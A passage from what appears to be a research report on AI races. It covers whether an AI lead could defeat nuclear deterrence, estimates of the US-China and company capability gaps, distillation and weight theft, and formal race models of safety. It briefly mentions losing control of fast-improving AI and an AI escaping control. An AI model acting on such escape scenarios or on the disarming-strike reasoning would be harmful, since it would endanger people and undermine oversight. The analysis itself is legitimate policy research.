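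However, the arithmetic also shows that it isn't enough to find a flaw in each method separately, because the methods can be combined. Suppose the attacker also has missile defences that stop 90 percent of incoming missiles, and each surviving launcher fires one. The chance that a given launcher lands a missile falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 74 percent. Neither measure would come close to that on its own. The attacker would still face about a one-in-four risk of a nuclear explosion on its own territory.

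Experts disagree about whether an advantage like this would be worth much. The dominant academic view is that an attacker that destroys 90 percent of Russia's weapons has gained little, because the remaining 10 percent would devastate the attacker. The other view, which has long been US government policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state able to limit the damage can make more credible threats. If the second view is right, AI could give a leader more leverage over nuclear-armed rivals long before the leader could disarm them. That still wouldn't be a decisive strategic advantage, since the rivals could do terrible harm if they felt cornered.

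### The price of missile defence

Attackers currently have the advantage over missile defences. Interceptors have to hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour of launch, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

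*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that such barriers are mainly a matter of cost. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. If only the leader had this advantage, it could afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that have always been too expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country that relies on interceptors runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the country with the missiles would run out first.

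But that example depends on a hundredfold cut in the cost of interceptors. With the tenfold cut Pimpale forecasts, an interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could regain the advantage by adding decoys. A leader with a much larger economy might still be willing to match its rival's spending dollar for dollar.

The tenfold cut is itself optimistic. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 percent on making and launching their products. If AI did all the research and office work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production to become roughly 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Some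 of that is possible, because AI could do the engineering work included in production and suppliers' prices would fall too. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing. It can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. He doesn't assume any progress in robotics, which could cut costs further.

The lagging country could also build more missiles, but Pimpale expects each missile to cost more than the leader would spend to counter it. A treaty limiting defences might help, but he thinks the leader would have little reason to sign one.

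### Attacks on command systems

If AI could stop the order to retaliate from getting through, the leader might not need to find every weapon. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to do this, but also the hardest to assess, because the systems that carry the order are secret and outsiders don't know how vulnerable they are. Pimpale doubts that anyone could disable a rival's warning systems outright, but thinks AI could find weaknesses that an attacker could use to confuse or delay them.

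States have prepared for the loss of their leaders and communications. American nuclear command depends on more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States lie at least 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had Perimeter, a system designed to pass on the order to retaliate if its leadership went silent.

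An attacker can't test its methods on the real network either, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war, so it would have to practise on a model built from incomplete information. The same is true of the rest of a disarming attack, which has to work the first time. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would then risk his country on that claim.

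AI could also improve deception. In the interview, Lalwani cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who has written that AI could help states hide and mislead well enough to offset an opponent's better sensors. Winter-Levy adds that Geist thinks some detection problems may be computationally impossible even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

### Whether rivals would have time to adapt

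Nobody can settle these disagreements by observation yet. Horowitz says there isn't enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. He considers only AI built for particular tasks, not AGI, so his doubts apply less to Aschenbrenner's scenario than to current military projects.

To overcome nuclear-armed rivals, the maker of a superintelligence would have to turn it into a military advantage faster than they could respond. Katzke and Futerman, much like Bostrom, expect rivals to keep rough parity if AI improves gradually. Suppose a country is a year ahead in AI and needs five years to build the satellites and interceptors its AI has designed. After one year, its rival would have AI as good as the one that designed them, and could spend the other four years designing decoys and quieter submarines. The leader's AI would have improved by then, but the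 rival might not need the best AI to build a good enough decoy.

Military technology also spreads. Pruet and colleagues point out that a capable enough AI could work out technical secrets on its own, much as academic researchers independently discovered an encryption method that British intelligence had kept secret for years. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary quoted in the paper, compares the leader's armed forces to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut, because they may be slow to use the technology they have.

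The leader has a better chance with improvements that need no new equipment. If its AI suddenly got much better at interpreting data its satellites already collect, rivals might not know, whereas they would see thousands of new interceptors going into orbit and could react. A rapid intelligence explosion would make sudden, hidden improvements more likely, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that it could change their assessment. They still expect militaries to need time to test new capabilities and develop procedures, and political leaders to hesitate.

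Even a false belief that AI could disarm a country might be dangerous. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to reliably locate missile submarines could weaken a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Such a state might build more warheads, let lower-ranking officers launch them, or spend less time checking alarms. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. He might have decided differently if he had had less time to think or had trusted the machine more. Horowitz argues that the more confident states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in such risky ways.

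In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude that the race for AGI makes little sense whether or not nuclear deterrence survives. They argue that if it survives, the winner won't rule the world, and if it doesn't, everyone is in greater danger because countries will take large risks to keep their ability to retaliate. Their argument is strongest if states have time to notice what is happening. A leader that disarmed its rivals before they noticed would escape some of these dangers, but it would have to succeed on the first attempt.

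### Dominance without war

A leader might instead try to get its way through wealth, cyberattacks or persuasion. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that whoever quietly used AI to deliver fusion power or a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world". But economic power has not made North Korea give way on the matters it cares about most. Winter-Levy calls the record of using sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states extremely mixed, and says even that is generous.

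That record comes from weaker tools than a superintelligence might have. Nuclear weapons also protect a government much better against invasion than against its own people. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite having thousands of warheads. A leader with very persuasive AI might encourage a similar collapse in a rival, or convince the rival's leaders that cooperation suited them. Either would give it influence without having to defeat the rival's submarines. Whether this would be a DSA depends on whether the rival could still resist if the influence failed. Russia kept the Soviet arsenal and can still refuse American demands. Persuasion or wealth would lead to the kind of domination Bostrom describes only if a rival gave up its weapons or became too poor to maintain them.

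### What this means for safety

A leader that cannot disarm its rivals may still be able to invest in safety. If it has nuclear weapons too, or an ally that would use them on its behalf, a rival that catches up can't easily conquer it. Giving up some of its lead for safety would therefore harm it less than Aschenbrenner's account implies.

A leader that couldn't overcome its nuclear-armed rivals couldn't force them to follow safety rules. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He expects China to accept because it would know it had lost. If China could still retaliate, it could refuse and continue its own programme, so the terms would have to appeal to it for other reasons.

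Disarming its rivals would give the leader more power over their AI systems, but it might leave it less opportunity to make its own systems safe. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when, in theory, the risk of losing control of it is highest. The leader would have to solve alignment in that short period, while using some of its best AI systems to design sensors and interceptors.

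## How large are AI leads now, and how long do they last?

In 2026, the top American AI companies overtake one another every few weeks or months, and the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones.

### Leads between companies

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead is about seven weeks. These figures run to about July 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the analysis.

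The count exaggerates the turnover between companies because it includes cases where a company replaces its own leading model. For example, OpenAI led for about six months from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scores 156.6 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released two weeks later, scores 157.7, but each score's uncertainty range is about ten points wide.

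### Leads over open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match closed ones, which stay on their developers' computers, shows roughly how long a new ability stays with the company that built it. Epoch AI puts this lag at an average of four months for January to late May 2026, slightly more than the three months it found for 2023 to October 2025.

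For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and looks for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This method is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scores. If it needed the higher score outright, the average gap would be six months. A cruder check gives a gap of about seven months, since the open models were 8 points behind on average and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

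*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the comparison used 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, where a model has to work through a long attack on a simulated network.

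### The gap between the United States and China

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the national gap looks much like the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. The same method gives a similar gap for 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. American models first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release, and the gap grew with each day that no better Chinese model appeared.

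Other estimates are close to this. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months. DeepSeek wrote that its V4 model trailed the best models by three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model in April and put it eight months behind. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. The best single estimate for publicly released models is about seven months, give or take two.

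News reports sometimes give a much smaller gap because they measure it in percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent. A gap in percent can shrink while the gap in months stays the same, because test scores can't exceed 100 percent and followers catch up in score once the leaders are near that limit.

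CAISI's results show how much depends on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

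CAISI combines such results by estimating a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model, much as examiners do with exam questions and students. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 on this scale, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 should solve it about 7 percent of the time.

### Why public comparisons can mislead

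The true American lead is probably longer than these figures, since the companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before the public could use it. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, adds two months to the gap, by its writer's personal estimate, because Epoch dates models by their public release. It argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

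Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about two months behind. CAISI's eight-month figure came from tests it had fixed in advance, some of them private.

Published estimates can also overstate a lead. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, but two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, each rest on a single test, and DeepSeek did badly on both. The gap would probably have looked smaller if all nine tests had counted equally. Epoch leaves out any model without enough public results, which could include a strong new Chinese one.

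Within weeks of its release by Moonshot in July 2026, Kimi K3 was judged to be ahead of leading American models on one skill and well behind them on another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building website interfaces, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested its hacking skills and found it well behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The hacking result is uncertain because CAISI estimated the model's overall ability from only 41 tasks.

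### How leads wear away

ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. The companies can read published research and blog posts, hear ideas from people who move between companies, and adopt methods that American companies have already paid to test. They can also wait to buy training data and the simulated environments in which models practise tasks, since suppliers often sell both far more cheaply once they are a few months old.

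The most disputed shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. A follower can do this through ordinary paid access. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it reported a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

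The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation narrows the American lead. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this should give a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving roughly the gap that others observe. That agreement doesn't strongly confirm the estimate, because IFP had little evidence about the effect of distillation, and other shortcuts must explain some of the difference too. ChinaTalk thinks that without any of these shortcuts, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

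American companies have started to defend against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning that their models write before answering, and use software to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also helps less with programming, because customers still see the code and the model's actions, and a follower can check the code by running it.

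Theft would erase a lead much faster. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale, on which only companies at the top level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People generally put AI companies at level two or three, and no quick fix would raise them to four or five within a few months. That assessment dates from 2025, and better AI might since have helped defenders as well as thieves. A thief would also need the skill to improve the stolen model and the chips to run it. A state with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run far fewer copies, so it would have the leader's best model but get less output from it.

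Sabotage can shorten a lead by slowing the leader down. A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might hack the rival's data centres or even attack them with missiles. According to *Against racing to AGI*, nobody can currently prevent such attacks if the attacker has enough resources, though it's uncertain how far states would go.

### What could make leads longer

Computing power is the leader's most solid advantage. Epoch's Anson Ho, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to find better methods faster than companies with many, which can run more experiments. China's six leading AI companies also earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which limits what they can spend on chips. Tighter export controls could widen the gap in computing power, particularly if they stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

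But even a large advantage in computing power gives a fairly short lead, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. On IFP's figures, an advantage of 16 to 1 gives a lead of only about a year.

Secrecy would help more, at least in the short run. If IFP is right, stopping distillation completely would nearly double the American lead over China. It would do less to extend one American company's lead over another, because both have plenty of chips.

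AI that speeds up AI research could change how large leads are and how long they last. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models, and cites the large gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 over their predecessors. Epoch's index doesn't show such an effect yet. Its top score rose only 6 points a year before the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. It has risen faster since then, but in a straight line, and a feedback loop should make it curve upwards.

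This is fairly weak evidence against a speed-up. The index covers only public models with enough test results, and AI assistance might be making up for research getting harder. Still, if the speed-up were large and mostly American, Chinese models should be falling behind, but AISI found that the gap in hacking skills was shrinking up to mid-2026. The warnings of late 2026 suggest the opposite, though Ahmed attributes them to chips and copying. Followers would also get some of the benefit of a speed-up, because programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research, and it is the one Chinese companies appear to have copied most and in which they are closest to the leaders.

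### How many steps ahead is enough?

*Against racing to AGI* suggests that a DSA depends on being far enough ahead of competitors. If so, a lead in months has to be compared with some measure of the gap in capability that a DSA requires. The paper numbers levels of AI capability from one upwards and gives the example of a country that might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15.

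The paper doesn't define a level, and 30 and 15 are only examples. As a rough conversion, we could count each new leader on Epoch's index as one level. At seven weeks each, 15 levels would take about two years, or longer if each had to be a substantial improvement, since some new leaders barely beat the old ones. The seven-month gap between the United States and China would be about four levels, and a 13-month lead would be only eight. The longest gap Epoch has recorded between the two countries was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

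Nobody knows how many levels a DSA would require. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat keeping a lead and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate problems for an American national project, and list how to measure the lead as an open research question. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the US would need just to slow down safely, and no one had a clear answer.

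The conversion also assumes that progress continues at its present pace. In an intelligence explosion, each doubling would take less time than the last, so seven months might cover many more levels. If the leader kept control of its systems throughout, a seven-month lead at the start might be enough.

This would be harder for a single company than for a country. A company's nearest rivals are usually other American companies with similar chips, and they may be only weeks behind when the intelligence explosion starts.

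## Why would being ahead leave more room for safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the idea that a lead can leave more room for safety. Later researchers have refined the model and in some cases contradicted it.

### The race when everyone knows the gap

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are:

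- 1 for a team that wins safely
- 1 − e for a team whose rival wins safely
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster

The number e measures enmity, from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap of Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If it chooses safety s and the follower lets it win, the follower can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s. To overtake, the follower would have to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, which means a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then also be just below s − Δ, since it gets 1 if its AI is safe and 0 if not. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

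s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or more simply, s > Δ/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without tempting the follower to overtake. Safety is at most 1, so a leader whose gap Δ is e or more can choose complete safety.

For example, if e is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and just under 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. Both safety levels match Armstrong and colleagues' rule, which is the gap divided by e (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1.

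The model measures capability in units of the extra work that complete safety requires. If that work took ten months, a gap of 0.2 would be a two-month lead, and the leader would spend four months on safety. The leader can spend more time on safety than the length of its lead because the follower also fears a disaster. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety work to less than two months, and it would rather let the more careful leader win.

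A follower that ignored the danger would take no precautions. To stay ahead, the leader could then choose a safety level of at most Δ, which is 0.2 in the example, or two months of work. Much of the room for safety in this model therefore depends on rivals also fearing the danger.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that developers then probably have to give up a smaller share of their score to reach a given level of safety.

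With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1), or µ/3 for two teams and µ/6 for five, so more teams leave the leader less room for safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Information has a less obvious effect. Armstrong and colleagues compared races where everyone knows all the capabilities with races where each team knows only its own, and with races where nobody knows any capability, even their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

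| Enmity and µ | Teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has no special reason to cut corners. Teams do have a special reason if they know they are weak, or if they are leading and can see a rival close behind.

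Whether it is better for teams to know only their own capabilities depends on the model's parameters. If each team knows only its own, only weak teams take large risks, so a risky winner is likely only when every team is weak. That becomes rare as µ rises. Extra teams can then slightly reduce the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win. With e at 0.5 and µ at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races, which remain fairly common.

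### Openness and careful companies

In his paper on openness, Bostrom applies similar reasoning to developers that publish their code and methods. If all developers had the same algorithms, only computing power and data would separate them, and more of them would be near the frontier. He expects that a large enough group would include at least one team willing to build superintelligence without adequate safeguards. If each rival independently had a 10 percent chance of being that reckless, the chance of at least one reckless rival would be 27 percent with three rivals and 65 percent with ten. A single such rival close behind would cut the leader's safety from Δ/e to Δ.

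Openness might also make rivals less hostile. Bostrom thinks developers would have less reason to put speed before safety if they expected to share fully in the benefits of AI even after losing the race. In the racing model, a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.8. If openness halved both the gap and the enmity, the level would still be 0.8. But Bostrom is more worried that openness would take away the chance to slow down. He thinks developers could reduce this loss by publishing early, when the knowledge would have spread anyway, and stopping before the final stage. But a developer that can stop sharing at any time hasn't credibly promised to share the benefits. He still thinks sharing safety techniques is good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

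Bostrom is unconvinced by the argument that close competition would make AI safer because other systems could restrain one that escaped control. Systems built from the same template might all have the same flaw, and a balance of power among AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people.

If being ahead leaves more room for safety, one possible strategy is for an unusually careful company to compete at the frontier. Even without a lead, it could spend its profits on alignment research and develop security practices for other companies to copy. With a lead of several months, it could use its first roughly human-level systems to work on alignment, or to produce demonstrations of danger that might persuade others to slow down. However, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's leaders would do this, and the leaders can always make a plausible argument for moving fast now to have influence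 later.

Helping such a company can backfire. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that divide their spending between safety and performance, and varied the price of computing power. In their model, subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often reduces the risk, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often increase it. In the racing model, where all teams are equally careful, a subsidy can do harm by erasing the leader's lead. Suppose e is 0.5 and a company is 0.4 behind, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8. A subsidy worth 0.4 would bring the two level, and then neither could maintain any safety. The subsidy would have to be worth 0.8, putting the company 0.4 ahead, to bring the risk back to 20 percent.

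### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a probability. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first one wins is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

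Here m measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5, and almost always if m is 50. The original model is the case in which m is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck has less effect on who wins. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chances of winning only a little, so states have less reason to do it. A developer in such a race can have room for safety without being ahead.

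The effect of knowing a rival's capabilities also depends on how uncertain the winner is. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. This supports the idea that a large lead reduces competition, provided both sides know about it.

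They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety is then partly a public good and each side can rely on the other to provide it. Dropping that assumption seems to bring the model closer to AI, since a company in second place can also release a dangerous system.

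*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) makes the frontrunner's chance of winning depend on its lead and on how uncertain the technology is. A country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85, and one that joins a moratorium has a level of 1. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If 0.85 is the chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster is worth 0, racing gives the frontrunner at most 0.85 on average. If both countries paused and the frontrunner still had a probability P of winning, it would get 1 − (1 − P)W on average. A frontrunner with at least an 85 percent chance of winning under a joint pause would therefore prefer one, however large W is. At even odds, it could be sure of preferring a pause only if W was no more than 0.3. The country behind may not want to pause, though, because it has less to lose by gambling.

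### Laggards who take risks

In the original model, a bigger gap is never more dangerous, because the follower never overtakes a leader that has judged the gap correctly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion by modelling a race that unfolds over time. In each period, two states decide whether to use a new technology or wait until they understand it better, and they can choose between a more capable version and a safer one. Their knowledge grows partly by chance, so the follower may catch up.

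If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a long lead is safer than a close race. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will cut corners because that is its only chance of winning, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they might well be caught, and those hopelessly far behind give up, but those in between can win only by cheating. The leader may also take more risks, to finish before the laggard does something reckless.

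Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a race of at least five rounds. Those who chose unsafe development in the first round tended to keep choosing it. The paper attributes this partly to fear of falling behind. It concludes that dangerous races can arise even among people who don't particularly like risk. A laboratory game is only weak evidence about companies or governments, which have far more at stake and more time to think.

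If Stafford and colleagues are right, a medium-sized lead over a bitter rival could be the worst position for safety. The American lead over China seems the most likely of the leads in the previous section to fit, because the two countries are rivals and China is only months behind.

### What happens when safety gets cheaper

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability one for one. A variable safety tax can be added by making the score c − ts, where t is the performance lost to complete safety. By the same reasoning as before, the leader can then maintain a safety level of Δ/(te). With a gap of 0.2 and e at 0.5, halving t from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 for the same loss of performance. Doubling the lead would raise safety by the same amount. In practice, some precautions probably reduce performance more than others. If basic tests reduce it only slightly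 and the last precautions reduce it a great deal, even a short lead could remove a good deal of risk.

Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements can also make things worse, through what they call risk compensation. For example, suppose a developer has a weak system with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and a strong one with a 30 percent chance, and would use the strong one if its risk were below 10 percent. If research cut the strong system's risk to 9 percent, the developer would switch, and the risk of disaster would rise from 2 to 9 percent. Everyone would be safer only if research cut the strong system's risk below 2 percent. Safety improvements are more likely to help when the rivals are very hostile, presumably because they would use the dangerous version anyway.

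Better safety methods can lead developers to take more risks only if the developers are currently holding back. A commenter on the EA Forum, in *notes on risk compensation*, doubts that they are, and thinks that if everyone is already going at full speed, safety work is good without this drawback. The effect should therefore matter most for a leader that is far enough ahead to keep its strongest system unreleased. With better safety methods, it might release that system sooner and lose some of the benefit of its lead.

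Faster AI progress may help safety. *Against racing to AGI* describes an argument often made for racing, that alignment research depends on progress in frontier AI. Stronger systems give researchers better examples to study, and may eventually do some of the research themselves. If so, a leader that slowed down early would delay its safety work too. It would do better to slow down later, once it had systems worth studying, which is also when Bostrom's six months of work on a finished system would take place.

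### Knowing how far ahead you are

A leader can use the rule Δ/e only if it knows Δ, and it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI competition with this limit, assuming that a company's internal capabilities become visible to others, and start to produce profit and risk, only after a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities also make it harder for companies to agree to slow down.

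In this model, a leader that underestimates its lead makes disaster more likely, which is bad for everyone, while one that overestimates its lead can lose the race. Suppose e is 0.5. If the leader thinks the gap is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 when it could have had 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent instead of 20. If it thinks the gap is 0.4 when it is really 0.2, it chooses 0.8, and the follower overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.6. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent if it had known the true gap.

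The United States underestimated its lead in the Manhattan Project, its effort to build the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that his colleagues could do more calculations and tests. They showed that this was improbable, but some still worried until the first test. The United States pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

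The leading AI developer would have a similar motive to assume the worst about its rivals, particularly if it expected the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. So even a developer with a long lead may not feel that it has room for safety.

### Races without a finish line

In the racing model, the first powerful AI ends the race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but there is no final goal to reach. Being first may also not be worth much. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and see what regulators will require. If being first matters less, e is lower and everyone has more room for safety.

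The basic argument still applies in a perpetual race. Askell and colleagues note that the leading company has less reason to trade safety for speed the further it is ahead of the second. They also cite economics research suggesting that such races tend to leave one company permanently in front.

But the leader would have to spend time on safety again with each new system. Suppose it starts six months ahead, spends two months more than its rival on the safety of each system, and regains one month each time because it has more chips. Its lead would shrink by one month per system and be gone after six systems. To keep its lead indefinitely, it would have to reduce the extra time it spends on safety or regain time faster.

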